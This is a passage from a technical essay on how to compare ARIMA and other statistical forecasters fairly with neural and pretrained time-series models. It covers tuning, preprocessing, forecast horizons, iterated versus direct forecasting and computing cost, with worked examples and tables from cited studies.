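Statistical models can also win because the neural networks received little tuning. Olivares and colleagues tuned only their networks' learning rate and number of training steps and otherwise relied mainly on default settings, while AutoARIMA selected its orders separately for each of about 105,000 series.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how much tuning matters for five well-known neural models. They searched up to 40 configurations at a time, varying the lookback, the learning rate, and the size and depth of the network, then trained the chosen configuration three times with different random seeds. On the Weather data at 96 steps, tuning reduced the MSE of the linear model DLinear by 15%, from 0.198 with shared default settings to 0.168.

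Gaps between competing models are often smaller than that. Averaged over 13 datasets, the MSEs of DLinear, PatchTST, TimeXer and iTransformer ranged from 0.48 to 0.51. Adding a fourteenth dataset, recordings of brain activity called MotorImagery, put iTransformer far ahead, at 0.57 against 0.71 for the runner-up. On a smaller set of six datasets, the best model was TimeXer, DLinear or iTransformer, depending on which of the four horizons was left out.

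Brigato and colleagues also built a sixth model, iPatch, which had the best average rank. But a Friedman test, which checks whether models' ranks differ by more than expected by chance, showed no significant difference among the six (p = 0.95). The published version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and reached the same conclusion.

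For a comparison with ARIMA, this means that the choice of network matters less, and its tuning more, than papers suggest. If a new network beats an untuned DLinear by 10%, the whole gain may come from a better hyperparameter search.

Giving every model the same settings doesn't mean the settings suit each model equally well. Abdelmalak (2025) points out in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* that most methods are compared at a lookback of 96 steps. DLinear's designers had warned that it underfits with fewer than 336, so the shared lookback handicaps it in a known way, much as requiring every model to work without a seasonal period would handicap ARIMA.

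A better standard than matching the number of configurations is to give each model the options a competent user would try, choose among them without consulting the test data, and report how many options each model had. Matching the number doesn't help because AutoARIMA's 96 possible combinations are small variations on one equation, chosen using only the training data, while 40 network configurations can differ enormously and need validation data.

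### Preprocessing

Some models transform their data internally. ARIMA differences its data, and PatchTST rescales each window before forecasting and undoes the rescaling afterwards. A plain neural network does neither. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated an example in which machine-learning models without differencing could barely forecast values above those in their training data, so the models failed on a rising series. They say it is a common mistake to believe that ARIMA can handle such series and machine learning can't, because an analyst can difference the data for any model.

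*Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models* (Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, 2026) tested this by running 11 models on about 29,000 M4 series with all 16 combinations of four reversible steps: a Box-Cox transformation (which evens out the variance), first differencing, seasonal differencing and standard scaling. The table gives the mean MASE of six models with no preprocessing and with the single combination that worked best for each model.

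| Model | No preprocessing | Best single combination |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.20 |
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.48 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 2.16 |
| Plain network (MLP) | 31.88 | 2.21 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 2.25 |

Without preprocessing, ARIMA seems much better than the plain network. With first differencing and scaling for both, they perform almost equally, at 2.20 and 2.21. A benchmark without preprocessing would have greatly favored the statistical models, an effect the researchers call structural preprocessing bias.

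Preprocessing can also make forecasts worse. A Box-Cox transformation alone raised ARIMA's error to 3.18, and the full set of four steps produced absurdly large errors for several models, partly because it included seasonal differencing of non-seasonal series.

The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat optimistic, because Padilha and colleagues chose the best combination using the same results they report. Their larger gains of 27–87% come from picking the best combination for each series in hindsight, which no user could do. They also didn't tune the models and used short lookbacks, only four values for quarterly series. The study is therefore good evidence that preprocessing can reverse a ranking, but weak evidence about which model is best.

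For ETTh1, a balanced setup might include five statistical forecasts: AutoARIMA and AutoETS with a period of 24, Theta, the average of those three, and a second ARIMA with sine and cosine terms for the weekly cycle. The seasonal naive forecast would be the baseline. The evaluator would tune the network over lookbacks from 96 to at least 512 hours, learning rates, network sizes, and whether to rescale each window, and would run it with several random seeds. Both sides would try the data with and without a variance-stabilising transformation and choose among their variants on the validation hours. The evaluator would check the orders AutoARIMA picked for each of the seven channels before scoring anything on the test period.

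## Cover the same horizons for every model

The ranking of two forecasters can change with the horizon, even when both have the right data and a sensible setup. Long-horizon papers usually report four horizons, and each score averages the errors over all steps up to that horizon. On ETTh1, "horizon 720" means the average error over hours 1 to 720, so it includes the easy first day as well as the hard fourth week. A method that follows the last few hours closely may do best at the early steps, while one that estimates the daily cycle and general level well does best later. An evaluator who runs the network at four horizons and ARIMA at only one can't tell whether their ranking changes.

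### How errors grow with the horizon

The first-order autoregression, the simplest ARIMA model with a memory of past values, is enough to work out the effect exactly. If x is the distance of the series from its mean, the model is

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ₊₁

where φ lies between −1 and 1 and the shocks ε are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Substituting the equation into itself h − 1 times gives

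xₜ₊ₕ = φʰxₜ + εₜ₊ₕ + φεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + φʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁

Nobody can foresee the shocks, so the best forecast is φʰxₜ, and its error is the rest of the line. The variances of independent shocks add up:

error variance = σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²ʰ⁻²) = σ²(1 − φ²ʰ) / (1 − φ²)

As h grows, the forecast shrinks towards the mean and the error variance levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²), the variance of the series. If φ equals 1, the series is a random walk, so the best forecast is the last value and the error variance is hσ², which grows without limit.

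Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, for which the expected squared error of the last-value forecast grows in proportion to the number of days ahead. The average of 1, 2, …, H is (H + 1)/2, so the MSE of this forecast at a horizon of 720 days should be 721/97, or about 7.4 times, its MSE at 96 days. The table compares this rule, scaled to match at 96 days, with the scores that Zeng and colleagues reported for the last-value forecast on Exchange.

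| Horizon in days | 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk rule | 0.081 | 0.161 | 0.281 | 0.602 |
| Reported MSE | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.305 | 0.823 |

The rule works well up to 336 days but underestimates the error at 720. The test period is about 1,517 days, so only two 720-day windows fit without overlapping, and a single long currency swing could produce the extra error.

For electricity use, by contrast, the MSE of a one-layer linear model rises only from 0.140 at 96 hours to 0.203 at 720 hours, because the daily and weekly cycles are almost as useful for forecasting next month as for forecasting tomorrow.

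Rankings change with the horizon because forecasting well requires different things at different horizons. Growing errors don't change a ranking by themselves, since they affect every method. One of the processes Ebrahim and colleagues simulated is a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.7. To forecast it one step ahead, a method needs a good estimate of φ. Twelve steps ahead, the current value has a weight of only 0.7¹², or 0.014, so the method mainly needs a good estimate of the mean.

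### Iterated and direct forecasts

ARIMA programs normally iterate their forecasts. For the first-order autoregression, this means raising the estimated φ to the power h, so a small error in φ can grow. If the true φ is 0.97 and the program estimates 0.95, the weights on the current value differ by only 0.02 one step ahead, but after 24 steps they are 0.48 and 0.29. The table gives the effect on the MSE when σ² = 1. The extra MSE is the squared difference between the weights multiplied by the variance of the series (16.9).

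| Steps ahead | Correct weight | Weight used | MSE with the correct φ | Extra MSE from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 5.18 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 13.00 | 0.61 |
| 96 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 16.87 | 0.04 |

The mistake has its largest effect about a day ahead, and the effect then fades because both weights approach zero. It never adds more than 5% to the MSE. Most of the growth in error comes from shocks that no method could have foreseen. Error accumulation has only a modest effect on a stable series with a roughly correct model, although papers often cite it as the reason ARIMA fails at long horizons.

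If a differenced model has a constant that is 0.1 too high, its forecast is 9.6 too high after 96 steps and 72 too high after 720. The error grows in proportion to the horizon.

A direct forecast avoids feeding predictions back by estimating a separate equation for each step ahead:

xₜ₊ₕ = βₕxₜ + error

If the series is a first-order autoregression, βₕ equals φʰ. The iterated method then usually estimates this value more precisely, because it fits only one coefficient. With a lookback and a horizon of 96 steps each, a linear autoregression needs 97 coefficients with the iterated method and 9,312 with the direct method.

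Direct forecasts are safer when the model is wrong. Suppose an hourly load series has a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring hours and 0.90 between the same hour on consecutive days. An iterated first-order model gives the current value a weight of 0.95²⁴, or 0.29, in its forecast for the same hour tomorrow. A direct model estimates the weight as 0.90. With weight w and correlation ρ, the MSE divided by the variance of the series is 1 − 2wρ + w². This ratio is 0.56 for the iterated forecast and 0.19 for the direct one.

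The whole gap disappears if the iterated model includes the daily cycle. The seasonal naive forecast, which gives the same hour of the previous day a weight of 1, scores 0.20, and a seasonal ARIMA model can start from that forecast and improve on it. An evaluator who compares a direct network with a non-seasonal ARIMA will see ARIMA fall behind after a few hours and may blame iteration when the cause is the missing seasonal period.

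A direct network usually needs separate training for each horizon, so the 96-step and 720-step columns of a results table come from different networks, which give different forecasts for hour 50. ARIMA gives the same forecast for hour 50 in both columns.

### What the linear models showed

The original transformer generates its output one step at a time, which is slow and lets errors accumulate. Informer instead outputs the whole horizon at once, and later forecasting transformers mostly do the same. The models they were compared against all forecast one step at a time, so readers could not tell from the results whether the type of model or the forecasting strategy mattered.

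Zeng and colleagues suspected that the strategy explained most of the gains. To test this, they used the simplest direct model, a single linear layer that applies the same weights to every series in a dataset. The table compares its MSE with that of Informer and that of FEDformer, which was the most accurate transformer in their comparison.

| Dataset and horizon | Linear layer | FEDformer | Informer |
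|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 |
| Electricity, 720 | 0.203 | 0.246 | 0.373 |
| Traffic, 96 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 |
| Traffic, 720 | 0.466 | 0.626 | 0.864 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 |
| Weather, 720 | 0.326 | 0.403 | 1.059 |

The linear layer won in most cases, typically beating FEDformer by 20–50%, though the two were nearly tied on ETTh1 at 96 steps (0.375 and 0.376). The linear layer has no attention mechanism, so a model doesn't need attention to reach these scores.

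The experiment is less conclusive about the forecasting strategy. Separating the effect of the strategy from the effect of the model requires testing both a linear model and a transformer, each with iterated and with direct forecasts. Zeng and colleagues report no results for an iterated linear model, so their experiment doesn't show how much a linear model gains by forecasting directly. Adding one would take little compute, since it only requires fitting the same autoregression to predict one step ahead and feeding each forecast back in as input.

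At least on the ETT data, ARIMA probably did worse in the Informer paper mostly because of how it was set up, not because it made iterated forecasts. The ARIMA model that beat Informer at 720 steps in the 2022 rerun still made iterated forecasts.

### One horizon against four

The scores below are invented. In this example, a paper reports a network's scores at four horizons but ARIMA's only at the shortest. The last two rows show two possible results of running ARIMA at all four.

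| | 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 | Mean of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.3575 |
| ARIMA as published | 0.30 | | | | 0.30 |
| ARIMA, good full run | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.3525 |
| ARIMA, bad full run | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.4425 |

At the one horizon where both models were scored, the network is 7% better than ARIMA. Averaging each row makes ARIMA look 16% better, 0.30 against 0.3575, because ARIMA was scored only at the easiest horizon. Counting the best score in each column gives the network a 4–0 win, although another model was scored in only one of the four columns.

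All three readings could be wrong about the full comparison. If the good run reflects what ARIMA would have done, the network is better at 96 and 192 steps, while ARIMA is better at 336 and 720 and slightly ahead on average. If the bad run is right, the network is 19% better on average. A reader can't tell from the published row which run is right. The FITS table has the same problem, with 28 of its 36 ARIMA cells blank.

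Averaging over all the steps up to the horizon also makes a change of lead look smaller than it is. If the network's row came from one set of forecasts, its average error on steps 337 to 720 alone would be (720 × 0.45 − 336 × 0.37)/384, or 0.52. The good ARIMA run's average error on those steps is 0.45, which would make it 13% better there, compared with only 9% better in the 720-step column.

Neural models can also lack results at some horizons. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pretrained models on altered versions of the short, medium and long tasks in GIFT-Eval. TiRex-2 could run only the short tasks because its output length is limited. Toto 2.0 had an average accuracy rank of 2.1 on the short tasks and 5.4 on the long ones, even though it had one fewer competitor on the long tasks. A benchmark limited to short horizons would have placed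 Toto near the top. The study had no ARIMA or exponential smoothing baseline, so it doesn't show how the pretrained models compare with either.

### Experiments that change the ranking

The clearest reversal between a pretrained model and ARIMA comes from Ebrahim and colleagues, who extended their simulation from 12 steps to 48. They regenerated the nine processes and forecast them with eight methods. For six of those methods, the table gives the highest ratio of the method's error to the best method's error across all but one of the processes.

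| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Classical combination | 2.92 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.66 | 1.88 | 1.87 |

A user who wants to avoid bad failures would choose TimesFM-3 after a 12-step test and AutoARIMA after looking at steps 25 to 48. Part of AutoARIMA's improvement is probably arithmetic, because the same gap to the best method gives a smaller ratio when the best method's own error is large. That can't explain why TimesFM-3 gets worse. In the typical combination, TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method at steps 25 to 48 (a median ratio of 1.06 against AutoARIMA's 1.09), so the reversal concerns only the worst cases.

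The omitted process is growth that levels off. With 200 observations, the series had levelled off at about 200 before the forecast began, yet all three pretrained models predicted a decline. By step 48 the average forecast was 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. Over the 48 steps, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, against 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive forecast.

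Leaving this process out is defensible, because lengthening the horizon also moved the point at which growth slows, which changed the task. But the omission makes the pretrained models look more reliable at long horizons than they were. Accumulating errors can't explain the decline, at least for TimesFM-3, which produces the whole horizon in one pass and doesn't use its own predictions as input. A model that forecasts directly can still learn the wrong long-run behaviour. Ebrahim and colleagues designed the extension after seeing their main results, so it is exploratory.

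Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (2024), Cerqueira, Roque and Soares compared the network NHITS with six classical methods on 99,140 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from M3, M4 and a tourism collection. One step ahead, NHITS was about as accurate as Theta and ETS. At the last step of the horizon (6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months), it was more accurate than all six methods. The researchers note that a 1991 study of small networks and ARIMA had found the same pattern.

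The sample is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon on each type of model. Cerqueira and colleagues trained one NHITS on all the series in each dataset and fitted the classical methods to one series at a time. The advantage of NHITS at the last step could come from this pooling, its direct forecasting strategy or the network's design. The paper gives the scores by horizon only as bar charts. About 96% of the series come from M4, so the result mostly describes that collection. Over the whole horizon, NHITS beat Theta on only about half of the series, despite its better average.

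*Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of horizons, from 1 to 365 days ahead. It compares 11 models on the daily prices of 357 second-hand phones, laptops and other devices on Polish websites. The models include N-BEATS, a network of stacked blocks in which each block works on what the previous ones left unexplained, and LSTM, a recurrent network. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error over all the days up to each horizon.

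| Days ahead | Last value | Best of ARIMA, ETS and Theta | N-BEATS | N-HiTS | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.73 (ETS, Theta) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 1.55 | 1.59 (ARIMA) | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| 30 | 3.53 | 3.53 (ARIMA) | 3.33 | 3.35 | 4.69 |
| 90 | 5.92 | 5.75 (ARIMA) | 4.90 | 4.89 | 9.03 |
| 180 | 9.42 | 8.99 (ARIMA) | 6.78 | 6.75 | 16.24 |
| 365 | 17.51 | 14.94 (Theta) | 8.51 | 17.58 | 37.20 |

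A test that stopped at 7 days would have given no reason to use anything but the last price as the forecast. At 180 days, N-BEATS and N-HiTS both have an error 28% below that of this last-value forecast. At 365 days, N-BEATS has half the error of the last-value forecast, while N-HiTS does no better than it. The ranking of the statistical models also changes with the horizon. Theta is the least accurate of them at 30 and 90 days and the most accurate at 365.

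The models nearly tie at short horizons because Buczyński and colleagues smoothed each series with a trailing 30-day average before forecasting it. Tomorrow's average includes 29 daily prices that are already known, and the average a week from now includes 23, so the models have little left to forecast until the horizon approaches a month.

The statistical models in this benchmark made iterated forecasts and the networks made direct ones, the design that Zeng and colleagues had criticised. This difference can't fully explain the results, because LSTM made direct forecasts and still had more than twice the error of the last-value forecast at 365 days, while the iterated Theta came second. Buczyński and colleagues attribute some of the LSTM's failures to accumulated recursive errors, even though a direct model doesn't have them.

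I would not put much weight on the size of N-BEATS's lead at one year, because the three test windows for that horizon start only 30 days apart and overlap almost completely. The paper also reports that training ended on 30 June 2024 for every horizon, but the data end only nine months later, on 31 March 2025. Either the one-year models stopped training earlier than stated, or they trained on part of the year they were forecasting.

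Comparing errors across horizons in this benchmark can also mislead because the forecast origins may differ. In an additional test, Buczyński and colleagues trained each model once for a 365-day horizon and scored its forecasts at the shorter horizons. The last-value forecast has no training, yet its error on day 30 was 7.25% in this test and 5.80% when the models were trained for a 30-day horizon, so the two tests must have used different origins. Relative to the last-value forecast in the same test, the one-year N-BEATS did at least as well from 7 days onwards as the versions trained for each horizon. However, the one-year N-HiTS had almost twice the error of the last-value forecast one day ahead. A network trained only for the longest horizon may therefore do badly on short ones, and an evaluator has to check this before using one network for every column.

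### Which horizons matter

Benchmark designers disagree about which horizons to include. GIFT-Eval scores pretrained models on short, medium and long horizons, and the long ones run to hundreds of steps. Olivares and colleagues object that horizons this long have little practical meaning. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues instead gave each dataset one horizon, chosen to be realistic for that kind of data.

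The usual horizons of 96 to 720 steps have little to do with what forecast users need. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeking SOTA* that 720 steps cover 30 days of hourly data but only 7.5 days of 15-minute data. On the daily exchange rates, they span almost two years. The paper also argues that strong, persistent cycles dominate most of the standard long-horizon datasets. On such data, a long horizon mostly rewards a model for finding the cycle and repeating it, which a simple linear or statistical model can also do.

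There are still two decent arguments for long horizons. They expose faults that short ones hide, such as the predicted decline on a flat series, and some users need them. Buczyński and colleagues work with a company that rents out electronics by subscription and has to estimate what a phone will be worth in a year. For that purpose, only the price at the end of the year matters. On day 365, the error was 12.7% for N-BEATS, 28.2% for Theta and 29.9% for the last-value forecast.

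I think Olivares and colleagues are right about most hourly data. Few people need the load at 3 p.m. on a particular day four weeks from now, and someone planning a month ahead would probably forecast daily totals or peaks instead. Their objection is weaker when a decision depends on a distant value. For an in-use comparison, the best horizon is the one the user's decision depends on, as in *fev-bench*. A same-data comparison has no particular user, so it should cover a range of horizons.

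Choosing the horizons before seeing any scores matters more than how many there are. Brigato and colleagues found that the best of several networks changed when they dropped one horizon out of four, so an author who is free to choose the horizons can often determine which model wins. A benchmark with one horizon per dataset limits this, but it can hide that one model is better at early steps and another at later ones. Reporting the error for separate blocks of steps shows such differences and needs no extra forecasts.

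On ETTh1, the evaluator could forecast 720 hours from every origin and report errors for hours 1–24, 25–96, 97–336 and 337–720. Every method should use the same origins at every horizon. The test period has 2,785 origins with room for a 96-hour forecast but only 2,161 with room for 720 hours, so using all the available origins for each horizon would change the test data along with the horizon. ARIMA needs no extra fits for the longer forecasts, which add almost nothing to its running time. The network can be one model trained for 720 hours or a separate model for each block, as long as the evaluator reports which. Results for the last block need caution whichever model has the lower error, because the four test months contain only four non-overlapping 720-hour stretches.

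## Count and control the cost of the runs

Eefsen and colleagues attribute part of their blank ARIMA column to running time, the usual reason for leaving statistical models out of a large benchmark. Readers can check this excuse with a short calculation, and the result depends much more on how the evaluator schedules the fits than on ARIMA itself.

### Search, training and forecasting

Januschowski and colleagues divide the computing cost of a forecasting method into three parts. Search is the experimental work of finding a suitable model and its settings, training estimates the parameters, and forecasting applies the trained model. Let S be the number of series, K the number of forecast origins, and R the number of times the evaluator estimates the parameters during the test. Then

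total cost = search + R × (one training of the whole dataset) + S × K × (one forecast)

Training a local model once on the dataset takes S separate fits. Training a network takes one run per random seed, or usually one per seed and horizon if the network forecasts directly. R equals K if the evaluator refits at every origin, 1 if they fit once and update, and 0 for a pretrained model. Popular ARIMA and ETS programs estimate the parameters and forecast in a single call, so an evaluator can easily refit at every origin without having decided to.

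Older timings show how much the ranking by compute time depends on these numbers. Januschowski and colleagues report that R's automatic ETS took about 30 milliseconds per series on weekly retail data, including model selection. A recurrent network took an hour to train on a laptop without a GPU and then 100 milliseconds per forecast. The table extends these timings to more forecasts and adds an ARIMA model, assuming one second per fit. Both statistical models refit for every forecast, and the network trains once.

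| Forecasts | ETS | ARIMA | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 seconds | 17 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 4,000 | 2 minutes | 67 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 100,000 | 50 minutes | 28 hours | 3.8 hours |

The network becomes faster overall than ARIMA at 4,000 forecasts, but it never becomes faster than ETS, because its forecasting step alone takes longer than a complete ETS fit. If the evaluator retrained the network after every 1,000 forecasts, the network would take longer than ARIMA for any number of forecasts.

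Search time is harder to compare because papers often leave it out. In the 2022 study by Makridakis and his co-authors, tuning took about 21 times the networks' reported computing time. AutoARIMA searches during every fit, so its timings normally include the search. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) compared recurrent networks with ARIMA and ETS. They searched for each network's settings once, then trained the chosen version with ten random seeds, because repeating the search for each seed would have taken too much computation. That is a sensible saving, but it means the ten runs measure only the variation from starting weights and leave out any variation from the search.

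Januschowski and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, saw more than 80% of computing costs in production go to forecasting rather than training. During model development, most of the time goes to training. A benchmark is closer to development, so its timings can make a network look more expensive than it would be in daily use. Once staff time is counted, a method that needs an expert to tune it may also cost more than a slow one that runs unattended.

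### The Traffic dataset

Traffic takes the most computing time of the usual long-horizon datasets for a local model. It has 17,544 hourly readings from each of 862 road sensors. The test period is the last fifth, or 3,508 hours, which contains 3,413 overlapping windows of 96 hours. A script that refits ARIMA for every sensor and window makes 862 × 3,413 = 2,942,006 fits. At one second each, that takes 34 days on one processor core.

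The assumed one second per fit is probably too low for hourly data. In *Distributed ARIMA models for ultra-long time series*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) used fast settings to fit 150 ARIMA models with a 24-hour season, each to about 800 hours of data. This took 1.22 minutes on 32 cores, or at most 16 core-seconds per fit. The table gives the total fitting time on one core at 1 and 16 seconds per fit.

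| Schedule for Traffic | Fits | At 1 second | At 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit for every window, separately for each of four horizons | 10,940,504 | 127 days | 5.5 years |
| Refit for every window, one fit for all horizons | 2,942,006 | 34 days | 1.5 years |
| Refit for non-overlapping windows of 96 hours | 31,032 | 8.6 hours | 5.7 days |
| Refit every 30 days and update in between | 4,310 | 72 minutes | 19 hours |
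| Fit once and update | 862 | 14 minutes | 3.8 hours |

The slowest schedule takes over 12,000 times as long as the fastest, with the same model and data. The two fastest schedules also keep all 3,413 windows, and on stable data, refitting less often reduces accuracy only slightly.

Fitting once and updating at each origin still requires 2.9 million forecasts. At 10 milliseconds each, they take about 8 hours, compared with 14 minutes for the fitting. A program that carries the model's latest errors forward will be much faster than one that rereads the whole history at each origin.

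These are all single-core times. The ARIMA fits are independent, so 32 cores cut the 34 days to about one. Adding hardware speeds up network training less than proportionally.

Non-overlapping windows would also have required fewer fits than the sampling that Eefsen and colleagues used. At the shortest horizon, all nine datasets would have needed about 53,000 fits, while the eight ARIMA scores in the FITS table probably took roughly 92,600.

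### One fit for every horizon

The first row of the table shows an easy mistake. A benchmark script for direct networks starts a separate job for each horizon, so an evaluator who adds ARIMA to it will fit the same model to the same history four times.

ARIMA needs only one fit per origin, because the first 96, 192 and 336 hours of its iterated 720-hour forecast are also its forecasts for those shorter horizons. The evaluator computes the 720-hour forecast once per origin and averages the errors over the first 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps.

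The extra steps take little compute even when the model has many lags. Wang and colleagues rewrote their ARIMA models as autoregressions with 2,000 lags, which need 2,000 multiplications per step. A 720-step forecast therefore needs 1.44 million multiplications, which take a modern core a few milliseconds at most. They forecast 2,879 hours, or four months, from a single origin this way. The same fit also gives prediction intervals, because each further step adds only one term to the error variance.

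*Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, timed training and forecasting separately and found that a seasonal ARIMA took almost no time to forecast. It tested only one-step-ahead forecasts, but the arithmetic above suggests that times would be similar at longer horizons. Models that simulate their intervals are the exception. The forecasting program Prophet, which draws random samples to produce its intervals, was much slower in the same test. For exponential smoothing models, *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) found that simulating intervals required more computation than anything else.

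ARIMA has an advantage in compute when a study covers several horizons. Forecasting four horizons with direct networks takes about four times as much training compute as forecasting one, unless a single network forecasts all four.

### Measured times

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, November 2026) gives running times for all the main kinds of forecaster on the same task. The benchmark used five years of daily meter readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Every model forecast the next 30 days from each of 48 weekly origins. The table gives the time for all 48 origins and the MASE over the first seven days.

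| Model | Parameter estimates during the test | Time | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | none | 8.5 seconds | 0.673 |
| Chronos-Bolt | none | 11 seconds | 0.680 |
| N-HiTS, three seeds | one | 1.3 minutes | 0.691 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | none | 3.3 minutes | 0.674 |
| AutoETS | 12 per home | 4.6 minutes | 0.683 |
| AutoARIMA | 12 per home | 17 minutes | 0.683 |
| ARIMA with weather inputs | 12 per home | 28 minutes | 0.691 |
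| TFT (a transformer) with weather inputs, three seeds | one | 55 minutes | 0.781 |

The seasonal naive forecast scored 0.861. Neupane concludes that pretrained models offer by far the best accuracy for the compute they use. That seems right for this task, although Chronos-2 is only about 1.5% more accurate than AutoARIMA, and AutoARIMA's 17-minute run is acceptable for 38 homes. The difference in speed matters more at a larger scale. At the same rates, one round of forecasts for a million homes would take Chronos-2 about 78 minutes, while refitting AutoARIMA for each home would take about 26 days. The weather models' scores mean little, because most of the weather record appears to repeat a single year's data.

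AutoARIMA took about 17 minutes and N-HiTS 1.3, almost entirely because Neupane fitted them on different schedules. The local models were refitted at every fourth origin, which makes 12 × 38 = 456 fits at about 2.2 seconds each, while the networks were trained only once. AutoARIMA would have taken about 1.4 minutes with one fit per home, and N-HiTS would have taken up to 16 minutes if retrained 12 times.

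**GPU and CPU time.** Neupane's networks and pretrained models ran on a graphics processor (GPU), while the ARIMA and ETS software runs on ordinary processor cores. A GPU costs more to buy or rent, so seconds on the two aren't comparable. Break-even price ratios avoid the need for exact prices. If AutoETS and AutoARIMA each used one core, Chronos-2 was cheaper than AutoETS when a GPU-hour cost less than 32 core-hours, and cheaper than AutoARIMA when it cost less than 120. For TimesFM-2.5 against AutoETS, the break-even ratio is only 1.4, so AutoETS was probably cheaper. Neupane doesn't report how many cores AutoETS and AutoARIMA used, and each extra core would raise these ratios.

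Wall-clock time can mislead as a measure of computation even without a GPU. On a system with 32 cores, Wang and colleagues fitted one series of about 120,000 hours with ARIMA in 5.2 minutes and with ETS in 5.4 minutes. But ARIMA's order search ran on all the cores, while the ETS program can use only one, so ARIMA may have used up to 165 core-minutes against about 5 for ETS.

TimesFM-2.5 took 24 times as long as Chronos-2 for almost identical accuracy. The difference is probably due partly to how each package groups the series into batches, as well as to the models themselves. Theoretical complexity can't replace measured running time either. Several transformers from 2021 and 2022 were designed so that their computation would grow more slowly with input length than the original transformer's. But when Zeng and colleagues timed them on a GPU, forecasting 720 steps of the Electricity data,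 the original took 27 milliseconds, Informer 49 and Autoformer 164. Their linear model, DLinear, took 0.4 milliseconds.

Timings don't transfer well between datasets. AutoETS took about 0.6 seconds per fit on Neupane's data, 20 times as long as Januschowski and colleagues reported for ETS on weekly series. A paper that reports running times should therefore state the software version, the hardware, the number of cores, the length of the series and the number of refits.

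**Pretraining.** Chronos-2's 8.5 seconds exclude the time spent pretraining it. This is right for an in-use comparison, since the developer has already done the pretraining and the user can't avoid or reduce it. A comparison of total energy use should include a share of it. If pretraining took 10,000 GPU-hours (an invented figure), it would add 36 GPU-seconds to each job when shared among a million forecasting jobs, or 100 GPU-hours to each when shared among 100. Anyone who pretrains a model for a single study is in a similar position to the second case and should report all of the pretraining compute.

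### Fewer origins and fewer series

Using fewer test windows saves the most time for the least work. Every model stays as accurate as before, and only the measured score becomes less certain.

Using only non-overlapping windows loses little information. Neighbouring windows on Traffic share 95 of their 96 target hours, so the 3,413 windows contain only about 36 separate four-day stretches. But the spacing can introduce a pattern in the errors. All of Neupane's forecast origins fell on a Sunday, and the errors peaked 5, 12, 19 and 26 days ahead, which were all Fridays. A reader who didn't know this might think that forecasts are harder on day 5 than on day 6. On Traffic, a spacing of 96 hours would start every forecast at the same time of day. A spacing of 97 hours also gives 36 windows, but starts forecasts at every hour of the day.

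The origins should also cover the whole test period. In Neupane's benchmark, the best combination of models had a MASE of 0.49 from the origin of 24 November 2024 and 1.17 from the next one, a week later, when the heating season began. With only a few consecutive origins, the score could have been close to either value.

Sampling the series works well on a dataset like Traffic. Refitting ARIMA on each of 36 windows for a random sample of 100 sensors takes 3,600 fits, or an hour at one second each. The network can still train on all 862 sensors, because only the scoring uses the sample. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of that difference across series and n is the number of sampled series.

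That formula also shows why every model needs the same series and windows. Suppose each model's error varies between series with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 because a sensor that is hard to forecast for one is usually hard for the other. If both models are tested on the same 100 series, the standard error of the difference is 0.30 × √(2 × 0.1) / 10, or about 0.013. If ARIMA and the network were each tested on a separate random sample of 100 series, the shared difficulty would no longer cancel, and the standard error would be 0.30 × √2 / 10, or about 0.042. A real difference of 0.03 is more than two standard errors in the first design but less than one in the second, where it would be hard to detect.

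Scoring ARIMA on a sample and copying the network's score from a paper that used every window is also unfair, because the two scores cover different windows. Neupane's code prevents this by checking, before it computes any score, that all 24 configurations cover exactly the same homes, origins and days. When the evaluator can run ARIMA only on a sample, rescoring the network on that sample takes almost no compute.

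### Shorter histories and simpler models

Other ways to reduce computation change the ARIMA model itself and can change its accuracy, so an evaluator should try them on the validation period before relying on them.

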